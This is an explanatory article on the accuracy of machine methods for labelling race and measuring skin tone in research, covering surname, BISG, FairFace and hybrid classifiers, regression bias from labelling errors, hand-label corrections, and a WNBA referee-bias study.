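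For the image method, Lee and Velez entered each official's first and last name into a search engine, collected the five most recent pictures and ran FairFace on them. They averaged its probabilities, giving more weight to pictures that appeared higher in the results. To match the census categories, they merged Middle Eastern with White and combined Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian into one Asian category.

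The pictures may not show the official. A search for a councillor called John Smith may return pictures of five other John Smiths, and the procedure does not filter them out. Lee and Velez chose this approach partly because they had ethical concerns about building a collection of identifiable photographs, and they deleted the pictures after classifying them. They also note that finding photographs of every official is difficult or impossible.

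The image method's overall error rate of 18.8% therefore combines the search engine's mistakes with FairFace's, so it would be inaccurate to cite it as FairFace's error rate on portraits of known people. If the pictures show namesakes, the method measures what people with that name tend to look like. This can still help, because the pictures tended to agree with the benchmark when the surname alone gave two categories about equal probability.

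### The hybrid method

The hybrid combines the surname probabilities with the image probabilities and ignores the city. There are nine probabilities, five from the surname (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other) and four from the images. A multinomial logistic model turns them into a single prediction. For each category *k* other than White, it computes

log(P(*k*) / P(White)) = *a* + *b*₁*p*₁ + *b*₂*p*₂ + … + *b*₉*p*₉

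where *p*₁ to *p*₉ are the nine probabilities, and *a* and the *b*s are numbers that the model learns separately for each category. Lee and Velez fitted them on 70% of the officials, using the benchmark labels. The model can thus learn to rely on the surname when it suggests that someone is Hispanic, and on the pictures when they suggest that someone is Black.

They tested all six methods on the remaining 4,976 officials. The table gives the overall error rate and the false negative rate for each group, in per cent.

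| | Surname only | BISG | Fully Bayesian BISG | LSTM | Images only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 18.1 | 15.5 | 14.6 | 22.9 | 18.8 | **11.2** |
| White (73%) | 3.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Black (15%) | 90.4 | 50.4 | 39.8 | 98.1 | 42.8 | 37.0 |
| Hispanic (10%) | 13.6 | 11.3 | 11.8 | 53.2 | 90.9 | 14.2 |
| Asian (3%) | 33.1 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 48.5 | 28.5 | 27.7 |

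Labelling every official White would have given an overall error rate of 27%, so even the LSTM's 22.9% is a poor result. The surname and image methods have almost the same overall error rate but mislabel different people. The surname method labelled 88% of Black officials White, and the image method labelled 83% of Hispanic officials White.

Photographs predict race better than names do for Black officials, because observers usually agree on who looks Black and FairFace learned from observers' labels. FairFace classifies Hakeem Jeffries and Tim Scott, two Black members of Congress, as Black, while surname-based prediction classifies them as White. Neither people nor FairFace can reliably tell Latino faces from White ones, but a Spanish surname often identifies Latinos.

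Merging the categories probably made the image method worse for Hispanic officials. Suppose FairFace's probabilities for a face are 0.40 for Latino, 0.35 for White and 0.15 for Middle Eastern. Latino is the most probable category, but adding Middle Eastern to White raises White to 0.50, so the face counts as White.

The hybrid identifies Hispanic officials almost as well as predictions from surnames, and Black officials somewhat better than predictions from pictures. Its lead over fully Bayesian BISG comes almost entirely from White officials, who make up nearly three-quarters of the sample. The hybrid mislabels 4.9% of them, compared with 9.5% for BISG. The two methods miss similar shares of Black officials (37% and 40%), and the hybrid misses slightly more Hispanic and Asian officials.

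Part of this lead may come from training rather than the photographs. The hybrid is the only one of the six methods trained on the benchmark labels of local officials, so only it could learn that most of these officials are White. Lee and Velez report that models they trained on other combinations of inputs also had lower error rates than the untrained methods. Decter-Frain, in *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity* (2022), likewise found that machine learning without photographs classified individuals more accurately than BISG in every state tested.

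Lee and Velez also report a "classification success rate of 0.93 or greater" for the hybrid. This figure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), not the accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. A model can have an AUC this high and still put 37% of Black officials in the wrong category, if it often rates White as the most probable category for them.

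A language model can match the hybrid without photographs. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash the names and cities of 1,000 of Lee and Velez's officials. The model agreed with the benchmark 90.4% of the time and the hybrid 88.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. With names alone, the model's agreement fell to 81.4%. It relies heavily on the city, so its errors might depend on the city's racial make-up, as BISG's do.

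Dasanaike also had an AI agent check 108 officials against web sources, and it found that four had the wrong benchmark label. If labels are wrong about as often across the whole benchmark, some of the predictions counted in the hybrid's 11.2% error rate are correct.

### How the errors change a regression

Lee and Velez then used the labels to test whether cities with larger minority populations elect more minority officials. Their regression predicts an official's race from the Asian, Black and Hispanic shares of the city's population, adjusting for the state, the decade and details such as incumbency. They ran it once with the benchmark labels and once with each method's predictions.

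With the benchmark labels, a rise in a city's Black share from 1% to 42% increases the probability of a Black official by 32 percentage points. The estimated increase is 22 points with the hybrid, 48 with BISG, 38 with fully Bayesian BISG and 2 with surnames alone. Using surnames alone would therefore make the effect look negligible, and using BISG would overstate it by half.

Why do some methods overstate the effect and others understate it? In a simple regression with one explanatory variable, the estimated slope is

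true slope + Cov(*x*, *u*) / Var(*x*)

where *x* is the city's Black share and *u* is the error in the label, meaning the predicted label minus the true one. If the errors are unrelated to *x*, the second term is zero and they only make the estimate less precise. If the errors tend to rise with *x*, the slope is too steep, and if they tend to fall, it is too shallow.

Even haphazard mistakes in racial labels are related to *x*. If Black is coded as 1 and everyone else as 0, errors are always −1 for Black officials and +1 for everyone else. Cities with more Black residents have more Black officials, so they have more errors of −1, and the slope shrinks. If a method's error rates are the same in every city, the slope is multiplied by the share of Black officials correctly labelled minus the share of others wrongly labelled Black, the same factor used above for the news photographs. The next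 table compares that prediction with what Lee and Velez found.

| Labels | Shrinkage factor | Expected effect (points) | Effect found (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| Hybrid | 0.61 | 19 | 22 |
| Fully Bayesian BISG | 0.56 | 18 | 38 |
| BISG | 0.45 | 14 | 48 |
| Surname only | 0.09 | 3 | 2 |

The calculation is rough because it ignores the regression's other variables, but it comes close for the hybrid and surname methods. Their estimates are too low mainly because they miss Black officials everywhere. The calculation also predicts low estimates for both versions of BISG, but theirs were high, so their error rates must differ between cities. BISG uses a city's Black share to predict an official's race, so it mislabels non-Black officials as Black in cities like Ferguson and misses Black officials in mostly White cities. Regressing BISG's labels on the city's Black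 share then partly recovers the assumption used to make them.

Lee and Velez conclude that the hybrid is closest to the benchmark in almost all cases. This is clearly true for Hispanic officials. When the Hispanic share rises from 2% to 42%, the benchmark effect is 13 points, the hybrid is within one point of it, and the two versions of BISG give 17 and 18. It is less clear for Black officials, since fully Bayesian BISG is 6 points too high on this measure and the hybrid is 10 points too low. The hybrid's error is perhaps preferable because it understates a real effect.

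*Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates* explains that researchers are supposed to add up BISG's probabilities across many people. BISG's designers did not intend it to give each person a single race. Lee and Velez assigned each official the most probable category because their regression requires one. Of the political science studies they reviewed that use surname-based or BISG predictions, almost a third do the same. Lee and Velez also tried three approaches that use the probabilities and got similar results. This is not surprising, because a probability that depends too much on the city is still wrong even if it isn't converted to a single category.

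Labelling errors also cause bias when race is the explanatory variable. Suppose 60% of White people and 50% of Black people vote. If 10% of those labelled White are Black, and 30% of those labelled Black are White, turnout will appear to be 59% for White people and 53% for Black people, a gap of 6 points instead of 10. *STRATA* (2025), which presents another name-and-location model, warns that high overall accuracy does not prevent this bias, because each group's estimate mixes the true values of several groups.

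The turnout example assumes that mislabelled people vote at the same rate as the rest of their group, but often they don't. BISG's error rate for Black voters in North Carolina rises by 3.7 percentage points for every extra $10,000 of neighbourhood income, according to *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026). The Black voters whom BISG labels correctly are therefore poorer than Black voters overall, which biases any comparison involving income or something related to it.

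### Why small groups come out too large

The count of a small group can be far too high even when error rates are low, and the distortion grows as the group gets smaller. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a sample, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% (a false negative rate of 10%) and a specificity of 95% (a false positive rate of 5%). The share it reports is

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 + 0.0475 = 0.0925

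or 9.25%, nearly twice the true share. More than half of the people it assigns to the group do not belong there, because people outside the group outnumber its members by 19 to 1.

The classifier also makes growth look slower than it is. If the group doubles from 5% to 10% of the sample, the reported share rises from 9.25% to 13.5%, an increase of only about 46%. Lee and Velez found a similar distortion in their data. The benchmark shows the Black share of local officials rising since the 1950s, and every method except the hybrid understated the rise.

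A less sensitive method can make the count too low instead. The test sample included 736 Black officials. Based on the error rates, the surname method would have counted about 105 and the hybrid about 570. Lowering the probability required to label someone Black would make the hybrid more sensitive. Lee and Velez show that it can find 80% of Black officials this way, but it then also labels 10% of the other officials Black. The count would then be too high, at about 1,010.

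Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can reverse the calculation:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05, the correct answer. But the error rates must be those for the sample being corrected, and a single pair of rates cannot correct a regression if the rates differ from city to city.

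### Correcting an estimate with hand labels

A more general solution is to label a random subsample by hand and use it to correct the estimate. Egami and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning to do this for text. Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis*, extended it to images, including photographs of protests and news pictures of migrant caravans. They show that ignoring even the small error rates of very accurate systems can cause substantial bias.

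The method replaces each person's machine label with a corrected one:

corrected label = *g* + (*R* / π) × (*Y* − *g*)

Here *Y* is the hand label, 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and *g* is the machine's prediction of it. *R* is 1 for people in the hand-labelled subsample and 0 for others, and π is the probability that the researcher selected that person for the subsample. For people outside the subsample, the corrected label is the machine's prediction. For people inside it, the formula adds the machine's error, multiplied by 1/π so that it also represents similar errors among people without hand labels.

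If the classifier from the last example is applied to 2,000 officials, 100 of whom belong to the group, it labels 185 of them as members (90 correctly and 95 wrongly), or 9.25%. The researcher picks 400 at random to label by hand, so π is 0.2. If the subsample is typical, it contains 2 members whom the classifier missed and 19 non-members whom it wrongly included. Each miss adds 1/0.2 = 5 to the total and each wrong inclusion subtracts 5. The corrected total is 185 + 10 − 95 = 100, the true number of members.

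The estimate will vary around the truth depending on which subsample the researcher draws. But it will be right on average, however bad the classifier is, because *R*/π averages 1 over all possible subsamples, and *g* then cancels out. A better classifier only makes the estimate more precise.

In this example, the corrected estimate based on the raw machine labels has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, no better than an estimate from the 400 hand labels alone. Design-based supervised learning instead uses the hand labels to train a model that predicts *Y* from the machine's label and other information, then uses that model's output as *g*. Only about half of the people whom the classifier puts in the group belong there, so 0.49 is a better prediction for them than 1. Using these predictions reduces the standard error to about 0.9 points.

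To correct a regression, the researcher uses the corrected labels as the outcome. A person whom the classifier wrongly included gets an odd-looking label of 1 − 5 = −4, but the labels only have to be right on average. The correction works even if the errors depend on the city, as BISG's do, because the random subsample contains the same pattern of errors. For Lee and Velez's question, the correction should move both the hybrid's 22 points and BISG's 48 towards the benchmark's 32, with wider margins of error. At 30 cents per official, labelling a random 1,000 would cost $300, compared with about $5,000 for all 16,000.

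The researcher must know each person's probability π of being included in the subsample, and π must be above zero for everyone. A subsample of officials whose photographs were easy to find would not work, because the classifier may make different errors on the rest.

The hand labels must also be correct. If crowd workers label some Hispanic officials White, the correction will reproduce that mistake, because it moves the estimate towards the one the workers would have produced by labelling everyone. If the labels record ascribed race, the corrected estimate will also be of ascribed race, however large the subsample.

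Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, criticises existing corrections because they need some error-free hand labels and often give large standard errors. Nakamura's alternative assumes that coders' labels depend only on the text or image, which holds if coders see nothing else. Lee and Velez's benchmark would not meet this condition for photographs, because many of its labels came from websites, news articles and organisations' lists.

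## Computing skin tone from pixels: the children's-book method

A program can compute skin tone from the pixels of a picture without using racial categories. Adukia, Eble and colleagues (2023), in *What We Teach about Race and Gender*, developed a method for this to find out which skin colours American children see in their books. They argue that computers can measure skin colour more objectively than race, because a computer can read the colour of every pixel, while perceived race depends on the observer.

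This is a good argument for printed drawings, since the colour on the page is what the reader sees. Researchers have since measured skin tone from photographs of real people, including basketball players and Brazilian election candidates. In a photograph, the score also depends on the light and the camera, so it measures skin tone less directly.

### From a face to a single number

The program first finds the faces. Existing face detectors had been trained on photographs, but over 80% of the pictures in a sample from the books were illustrations, so Adukia and colleagues trained their own detector on 5,403 illustrated faces. In tests, 93% of the areas it marked were faces, and it found 77% of the faces on the page.

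Next, the program masks everything except skin. A neural network predicts the positions of landmarks such as the eyes, nose, mouth and edge of the face, and the program draws an outline around the facial region. It then compares neighbouring pixels to decide which show skin. This worked for 81% of the 54,000 detected faces. Because the detector also missed some faces, probably only about six in ten pictured faces received a score. If the program missed dark faces more often than light ones, the faces in the books would appear lighter overall than they are.

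The program then sorts the skin pixels into five groups of similar colours, using a standard method called k-means clustering. It starts with five colours, assigns each pixel to the nearest one, replaces each colour with the average of its pixels, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Adukia and colleagues drop the two smallest groups, which tend to be shadows, highlights or things other than skin. They average the other three, giving larger groups more weight. An invented example shows the calculation, using the lightness score L* for each group:

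| Group of pixels | Share of pixels | L* |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly lit skin | 40% | 62 |
| Slightly shaded skin | 25% | 55 |
| Brighter skin | 15% | 70 |
| Shadow under the chin | 12% | 35 |
| Shine on the nose | 8% | 90 |

The face's score is (40 × 62 + 25 × 55 + 15 × 70) / 80 = 61.3. The method can remove small shadows, but a lamp on one side may leave half the face in shadow. The shaded pixels then form one of the largest groups and stay in the average.

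The basketball study, *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, changed two steps for photographs. Before clustering, it applies a filter that separates colour from brightness and removes pixels that do not look like reliable skin. After clustering, it averages all five groups, weighted by size, which would give 60.5 in the example. This is almost the same as the plain average of all the pixels, so the clustering has little effect and the filter has to remove the shadows and highlights. The filter can't correct a photograph in which the whole face is too bright.

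The choice of skin area also matters. To copy people's skin colour onto virtual characters, *True to Tone?* (2026) compared sampling the cheeks with masking the full face in portraits from the Chicago Face Database. How the two methods behaved depended on the person's appearance, and colour errors were consistently larger for darker skin.

### What L* measures

Adukia and colleagues convert the group colours to CIELAB before averaging them, because equal steps in CIELAB look closer to equal to people than equal steps in red, green and blue values do. Besides L*, CIELAB has an a* axis from green to red and a b* axis from blue to yellow. Skin has positive values on both.

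L* depends only on relative luminance, *Y*, the brightness of a colour as a fraction of the brightness of white:

*Y* = 0.2126*R* + 0.7152*G* + 0.0722*B*

L* = 116 × *Y*^(1/3) − 16

Here *R*, *G* and *B* are amounts of light, which the program recovers by undoing the curve that image files apply to pixel values. Green has the largest weight because human eyes are most sensitive to it. The second formula applies to all but the very darkest colours, which have a separate formula. A surface with a luminance of 0.2 has an L* of about 52, so it looks about halfway between black and white although it reflects only a fifth as much light as white.

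### Skin colour in a century of children's books

Adukia and colleagues applied the method to 1,130 award-winning books from 1923 to 2019. Their "Mainstream" collection contains books recognised by the Newbery and Caldecott awards, which honour literary or artistic merit in general. Their "Diversity" collection contains books recognised by awards that focus on particular groups, such as the Coretta Scott King Award for African American authors and illustrators.

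Faces in the Mainstream books were lighter on average than those in the Diversity books, and their skin tones varied less. When the researchers divided the scores into thirds, the middle third was the most common in both collections, with almost half of all faces. About 40% of Mainstream faces were in the lightest third, and about 40% of Diversity faces were in the darkest. Both collections included more medium and dark faces over time, but the Mainstream books of the 2010s had roughly the mix that the Diversity books had in the 1970s.

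Two other results depend on a second program, which predicts each character's race and age. Mainstream characters were lighter than Diversity characters of the same predicted race, and children were lighter than adults in both collections. Adukia and colleagues know of no definitive biological reason why children would be lighter. They suggest that illustrators may use brightness to convey innocence, but they also consider whether the program is more likely to label a light face as a child.

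The comparison within races has a similar weakness. Adukia and colleagues point out that the program applies the same rules to both collections, so its errors should be consistent. But as with the counts of small groups of officials, the same error rate distorts the results more in a collection with many White characters and few Black ones, because White characters mislabelled as Black make up more of the "Black" group and make that group look lighter. Some of the difference within races could therefore come from the race labels, though the overall difference between the collections could not.

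To validate their measures, the researchers had people code 30 stories and poems from a third-grade reading textbook by hand. The people and the programs found the same broad patterns: more than half of the characters were male, and dark skin was uncommon. This agreement supports general conclusions about the books, but it does not show how closely the score for any one face matches what a person would see. The hand coding took about 40 hours for 400 pages. At that rate, coding the whole collection would have taken over 16,000 hours and cost at least $244,000.

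### The typology angle and the hue angle

Many studies convert the colour to an individual typology angle instead of using L* alone. The angle combines lightness with yellowness:

typology angle = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

Higher angles mean lighter skin. Researchers usually divide the angles into six bands:

| Typology angle | Band |
|---|---|
| Above 55° | Very light |
| 41° to 55° | Light |
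| 28° to 41° | Intermediate |
| 10° to 28° | Tan |
| −30° to 10° | Brown |
| Below −30° | Dark |

A face with an L* of 60 and a b* of 15 has an angle of arctan(10/15), or about 34°, which is "intermediate".

In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang note that the angle's inventors developed it to describe how White people's skin tans, and acknowledged that it should include a* to represent other populations better. The angle also correlates poorly with experts' skin-type labels.

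The formula is also unreliable for photographs in which b* is close to zero, because a small change in lightness can move a face from one end of the scale to the other. If b* is 1, an L* of 55 gives 79° ("very light") and an L* of 45 gives −79° ("dark"). Black-and-white photographs have a b* of about zero, and a blue tint can make b* negative, which reverses the sign of the angle. The typology angle is therefore unsuitable for old newspaper portraits, for example, though L* still ranks their greys from dark to light.

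Thong and colleagues recommend keeping L* and adding a separate measure of whether skin is redder or yellower, the hue angle:

hue angle = arctan(b* / a*), in degrees

The hue angle of skin normally falls between 0° (red) and 90° (yellow). If the face in the example has an a* of 12, its hue angle is arctan(15/12), or about 51°. Two people can have the same L* and quite different hues. Thong and colleagues cite research showing that Asian and White skin both get darker with age, but that Asian skin also gets yellower and White skin redder, a difference L* doesn't measure.

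They tested whether hue matters with an algorithm that Twitter had used to crop images. They gave it 22,500 pairs of portraits and recorded which face it kept. It kept lighter faces over darker ones by about 61% to 39%, and redder faces over yellower ones by about 58% to 42%. The bias toward redder faces appeared among both light and dark faces, so a test based on L* alone would have missed it.

They also used an image generator to make the skin in face photographs redder, then used Microsoft's face-analysis service to classify whether each person was smiling. Its accuracy for people who were not smiling fell from 81% to 70%. Social scientists who compare people by L* alone may therefore miss differences in skin colour that affect how others treat them, though this evidence comes from software, not human observers.

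### How much the light changes the score

If twice as much light reaches the camera from a face, the face's relative luminance in the picture doubles. Photographers call this doubling of the light one stop, and it is a common adjustment on any camera. Before any correction by the camera, one stop can raise the skin-tone score, L*, from about 52 (at a luminance of 0.2) to about 69 (at 0.4), although the person's skin is the same.

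The same lighting error changes L* more for light faces than for dark ones. Because of the cube root in the formula, doubling the light multiplies L* + 16 by about 1.26. A dark face with an L* of 30 rises to 42, while a light face with an L* of 70 rises to 92.

The typology angle is no more stable. Doubling the light also multiplies b* by 1.26, so the angle for a face with an L* of 52 and a b* of 15 rises from about 8° to about 46°. The face's label changes from "brown" to "light", skipping two bands. The hue angle does not change, because a* and b* grow by the same factor, but it does depend on the colour of the light, since a yellowish bulb makes skin look yellower.

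Cameras usually set the exposure automatically, and many soften bright areas, so the error in a finished photograph may be smaller than 18 points. But automatic exposure can also cause errors, because a camera that adjusts to the whole scene may darken a face in front of a white wall and brighten the same face in front of a black curtain.

### Photographs tested against a colour meter

Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, measured how large these errors are in practice. They studied 345 people at a US test centre for face recognition, of whom 181 identified as Black and 164 as White. They took a reading on each cheekbone with a hand-held colour meter and used the average as the benchmark. The meter touches the skin and supplies its own light, so room lighting doesn't affect the reading.

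They compared the meter's L* with the L* of the same people's faces in photographs. They selected a circle of the face, removed outlying pixels and averaged the rest, instead of clustering the pixels. Nine cameras took some of the pictures on the day of the meter readings, and various cameras took the others over the previous one to five years. All the pictures came from the same building with standard office lighting, but the correlation with the meter was only 0.45.

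On average, a person's L* differed by 38 or 39 points between their darkest and lightest pictures, while the average difference between the Black and White groups was 13 points. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem for a typical pair of pictures, because each person had about 18 pictures and the range depends on the two most extreme ones. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, a range of 38 points across 18 pictures implies a standard deviation of about 10 points, which is still almost as large as the difference between the groups.

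Most of the variation came from the cameras. When Howard and colleagues used only pictures from the day of the meter readings and adjusted each score for the average lightness of that camera's pictures, the correlation rose to 0.78. It reached 0.92 for portraits that a trained operator took with one webcam in front of a grey background, after the researchers adjusted for the background's lightness in each picture. Under those conditions, a photograph is a good substitute for a meter for ranking people from dark to light.

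These correlations indicate how much a regression will underestimate the effect of skin tone. If the errors are random, the estimated slope is

true slope × *r*²

where *r* is the correlation between the photograph scores and the true skin tones. Taking the meter readings as the truth, a correlation of 0.45 shrinks the slope to 20% of its real size, 0.78 shrinks it to 61%, and 0.92 to 85%. A study that finds no effect of skin tone in pictures from many cameras may simply have measured skin tone too badly to detect one.

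An effect of skin tone that is missed in this way can also be mistaken for an effect of race. Howard and colleagues showed this using simulated face-recognition scores that depended on age, gender and the meter's L*, but not on race. They repeatedly resampled the 345 people and used a standard procedure to choose the regression variables. With the meter readings, the procedure included skin lightness 97% of the time and race 17% of the time. With lightness from the mixed photographs, it included lightness only 29% of the time and race almost always. Race is related to skin tone, so it can predict the outcome better than a poor skin-tone score does.

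Skin-tone scores from uncontrolled photographs are unreliable, which is a serious problem for studies that try to separate discrimination by skin tone from discrimination by race. Race labels for Black and White Americans are fairly reliable, so a regression that includes both measures favours race as the explanation, even if people are really reacting to skin tone.

### A program and human raters on police-style portraits

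*Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer, 2021) compares computed skin tone with human ratings instead of colour-meter readings. It uses mugshot-style portraits of African-American men from the MORPH dataset. Three raters assigned each portrait to one of six skin types, with example faces shown beside it. A program computed the typology angle from the skin pixels and converted it to one of the same six types.

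The researchers could correct the portraits' colours because the background is a standard grey that reflects 18% of light. The program finds the background, then multiplies the whole picture by the factor that makes the background correct, separately for red, green and blue. Correcting the three colours separately also removes an overall tint. If overexposure has raised a face's luminance from 0.2 to 0.4, the background is also twice as bright as it should be, so halving all the values returns the face's L* from 69 to 52.

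The program gave the same type as the raters' consensus for about 55% of the portraits, and the same or a neighbouring type for at least 96%. Any two raters were within one type of each other for at least 89%. The researchers concluded that the program matched the consensus about as well as two raters matched each other, and so could replace human raters. The comparison slightly favours the program, since a consensus smooths out individual raters' errors and should be easier to match than one person.

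*Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments*, the later published version by Krishnapriya, Pangelinan and colleagues, used six raters and 1,871 portraits and found much lower agreement. The program matched the raters' consensus exactly for only about 25% of the portraits and came within one type for 74%. All six raters were within one type of one another for 52%. The program's higher percentage doesn't show that it did better than the raters, because six people have many more chances to disagree than a program and a single consensus score. These figures don't measure how often two of the six raters agreed.

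The later agreement rates are weak evidence that the program can tell darker men from lighter ones, because the consensus ratings varied so little. They averaged 5.2, with a standard deviation of 0.65, so at least 92% of them must have been 4, 5 or 6. A program that gave every man a 5 would have come within one type of the raters more often than the real program did. It would also have matched them exactly more often, because 5 was the most common rating. The correlation between the program's ratings and the raters' would be a better test.

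In both versions, the researchers also chose the limits between the program's six types to fit the human ratings of these same portraits. The standard bands had not matched the ratings well. Choosing limits this way tends to inflate agreement, so a fair test would apply the limits to new photographs.

On average, the program rated skin about one type lighter than the raters did. In a few cases the raters chose type 6, the darkest, and the program chose type 2. Krishnapriya and colleagues think this is because the program averages only facial skin, including bright reflections on the forehead, nose and cheeks, while the raters saw the whole picture and may have judged from the shaded jaw and neck. The raters may also have been influenced by knowing that the men were African-American, in which case some of the difference would be the raters' error rather than the program's.

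### What controlled photography can and cannot fix

Using the same camera, lighting and background for everyone removes most of the differences between pictures that are unrelated to skin. If the background is grey, a program can use it to correct the remaining differences in exposure and colour. Dermatologists can correct colour more thoroughly. For *Hair Segmentation and Skin Characterization on Macroscopic Dermatological Images for Laser Treatment* (2026), researchers photographed 30 colour patches with the same equipment and lighting as the skin, measured each patch with a calibrated instrument, and adjusted the camera's colours to match the measurements.

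None of these corrections removes reflections on the face. A background correction multiplies every pixel by the same amount, so a shiny forehead remains brighter than the cheek beside it. The correction can also go wrong when the program misidentifies the background. The program rated one man in the MORPH portraits type 4 in three of his four pictures and type 2 in the other. That picture had larger bright areas on his face, and the program had counted some of his hair as background. The six raters' consensus for him varied by only one type across the four pictures.

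Researchers who use existing pictures cannot add a grey background, but if they know which pictures came from the same camera or photo session, they can subtract that group's average L* from each score, as Howard and colleagues did for each camera. This worked in their study because nearly everyone was photographed by most of the cameras, so the averages differed because of the cameras, not the people. If each sports team has its own photographer, subtracting the team's average would also remove any real difference in skin tone between teams. The adjusted scores could still be used to compare teammates, but not players on different teams.

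## Basketball referees: one study run with machine and human labels

Few studies label the same people by machine and by hand, then run the same regression on each set of labels. Kenneth Colombe, Alex Krumer, Rosa Lavelle-Hill and Tim Pawlowski did so in *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection*, a study of referees in the Women's National Basketball Association (WNBA), the top US women's league. Their sample was 505 players and 69 referees in 2,359 games between 2004 and 2014. They used FairFace and human raters to label race, and computed each person's skin tone from a photograph.

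The study follows earlier work on the men's league, the NBA. *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees* (Price and Wolfers, 2010) found that referees called more fouls on a player when the crew was of a different race from his. The *New York Times* had reported the finding on its front page in 2007. According to Brookings' *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, NBA referees became unbiased after the publicity. Colombe and colleagues asked how the same publicity affected a league that may have had no bias to correct.

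Their outcome is the number of fouls a player commits per 40 minutes of play. The main regression is

foul rate = α × (player is Black) × (share of the crew that is non-Black) + player-season effect + game effect + controls

The player-season effect accounts for how often a player usually fouls that season, and the game effect accounts for anything that affects everyone on the court, such as a strict crew. If the crew changes from all Black to all non-Black, α is the change in Black players' foul rate minus the change in non-Black players' foul rate. α is positive if referees are harsher on players of the other race and negative if they are more lenient.

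For skin tone, the researchers replace the α term with β × crew distance. Crew distance is the average absolute difference between the player's L* and each of the three referees' L*. For a player with an L* of 45 and referees at 40, 55 and 65, crew distance is (5 + 10 + 20) / 3 = 11.7.

### How the players and referees got their labels

Colombe and colleagues used one front-facing photograph per person, preferably an official portrait. They found 18% of the pictures through a Google search. They ran both versions of FairFace and coded a person as Black if either version did, which can only make the Black group larger, never smaller, than using one version alone. For example, a face that the seven-category version labels Latino counts as Black if the four-category version, which has no Latino option, labels it Black.

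For the human labels, one man and one woman independently marked each photograph "Black" or "non-Black" on first impression, and a third rater settled disagreements. Both methods measure ascribed race, which suits a study of how referees react to players' appearance.

According to the paper's appendix, the "94.8% agreement" between FairFace and the raters is actually a Cohen's kappa of 0.948, so "almost perfect" is the right description but the percentage sign is a mistake. Since about 63% of the players and referees are Black, a kappa of 0.948 implies raw agreement of about 98%. FairFace's kappa was 0.948 with one rater and 0.888 with the other, compared with 0.892 between the two raters. FairFace therefore agreed with each rater about as well as the raters agreed with each other, or better.

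Agreement on the referees alone was lower than this overall figure. FairFace labelled 23 of the 69 referees Black and the raters labelled 27, so they disagreed on at least four, and kappa for the referees can be at most 0.875. Both methods labelled 335 players Black and 170 non-Black, but not exactly the same players. Those FairFace labelled Black appeared in 33,606 player-games (one player in one game), and those the raters labelled Black appeared in 33,527.

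Skin tone does not fully explain why the machine and the raters disagreed about some referees. One referee whom only the raters labelled Black had an L* of 63, lighter than the average non-Black referee. Another had an L* of 42, close to the average for Black referees.

### Why four referees matter

A referee works about 20 games a season in crews of three. Changing one referee's label therefore changes the non-Black share of the crew by 33 percentage points in all those games. With about 19 players per game, that affects nearly 400 player-games a season, while changing a player's label affects only the games she plays in.

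Over the study's 11 seasons, FairFace's labels gave about 250 more appearances by non-Black referees than the raters' labels did. The two methods therefore disagreed about the racial make-up of the crew in roughly one game in ten, although they disagreed about only 2% of the people.

### The estimates for 2007 to 2010

The table shows the results for the four seasons after the publicity. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The intervals are approximate.

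| Labels | Estimate | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | −0.183 | 0.205 | −0.47 to 0.10 |
| Human raters | −0.258 | 0.046 | −0.51 to −0.01 |
| Only cases where both agree | −0.264 | 0.063 | −0.54 to 0.01 |
| Skin-tone distance, per L* point | −0.020 | 0.003 | −0.034 to −0.006 |

With the human labels, replacing an all-Black crew with an all-non-Black one lowers Black players' foul rate relative to non-Black players' by 0.26 per 40 minutes, about 6% of the average rate of 4.56. All four estimates are negative. Colombe and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection, in which referees who had not been biased became lenient towards players unlike themselves.

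The effect is significant with the human labels but not with the FairFace labels. The two estimates differ by 0.075, about half the standard error of either, and their intervals mostly overlap, so the difference in significance does not show that the two methods gave different answers.

Because both estimates come from the same games, their random errors are related, and comparing the intervals is not a proper test. The standard error of the difference is

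√(0.144² + 0.129² − 2ρ × 0.144 × 0.129)

where 0.144 and 0.129 are the standard errors of the two estimates and ρ is the correlation between them. The difference would be significant only if ρ were about 0.97 or higher, which is unlikely when the methods disagree about the crew in a tenth of games. Repeatedly resampling the games and calculating both estimates each time would give a direct test.

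Changing the seasons studied affected the estimate more than switching from FairFace to human labels did. When the researchers ended the period in 2009 instead of 2010, the FairFace estimate moved from −0.183 to −0.288.

Labelling errors could explain part of the difference between the two estimates, because they weaken the estimated effect most in the smaller group, as *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows. In 2007 to 2010, FairFace labelled 16 of 45 referees Black and the raters labelled 18. If the raters were right, at least 2 of the 29 referees whom FairFace labelled non-Black were Black. If those 2 were the only errors, the measured contrast between the two groups would be about 1 − 2/29 = 0.93 of the true one, which would shrink −0.258 only to −0.24.

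The rest of the difference must come from disputed players and from how the disputed referees happened to call their games.

The regression on cases where both methods agree probably doesn't show how much the disputed referees matter. It kept 16,508 of the 17,266 player-games, or 96%. Referees worked an average of 59 games each in these four seasons, so removing every game with either of two disputed referees would normally have cut the sample by about 13%. The researchers probably removed disputed players but kept the disputed referees' games.

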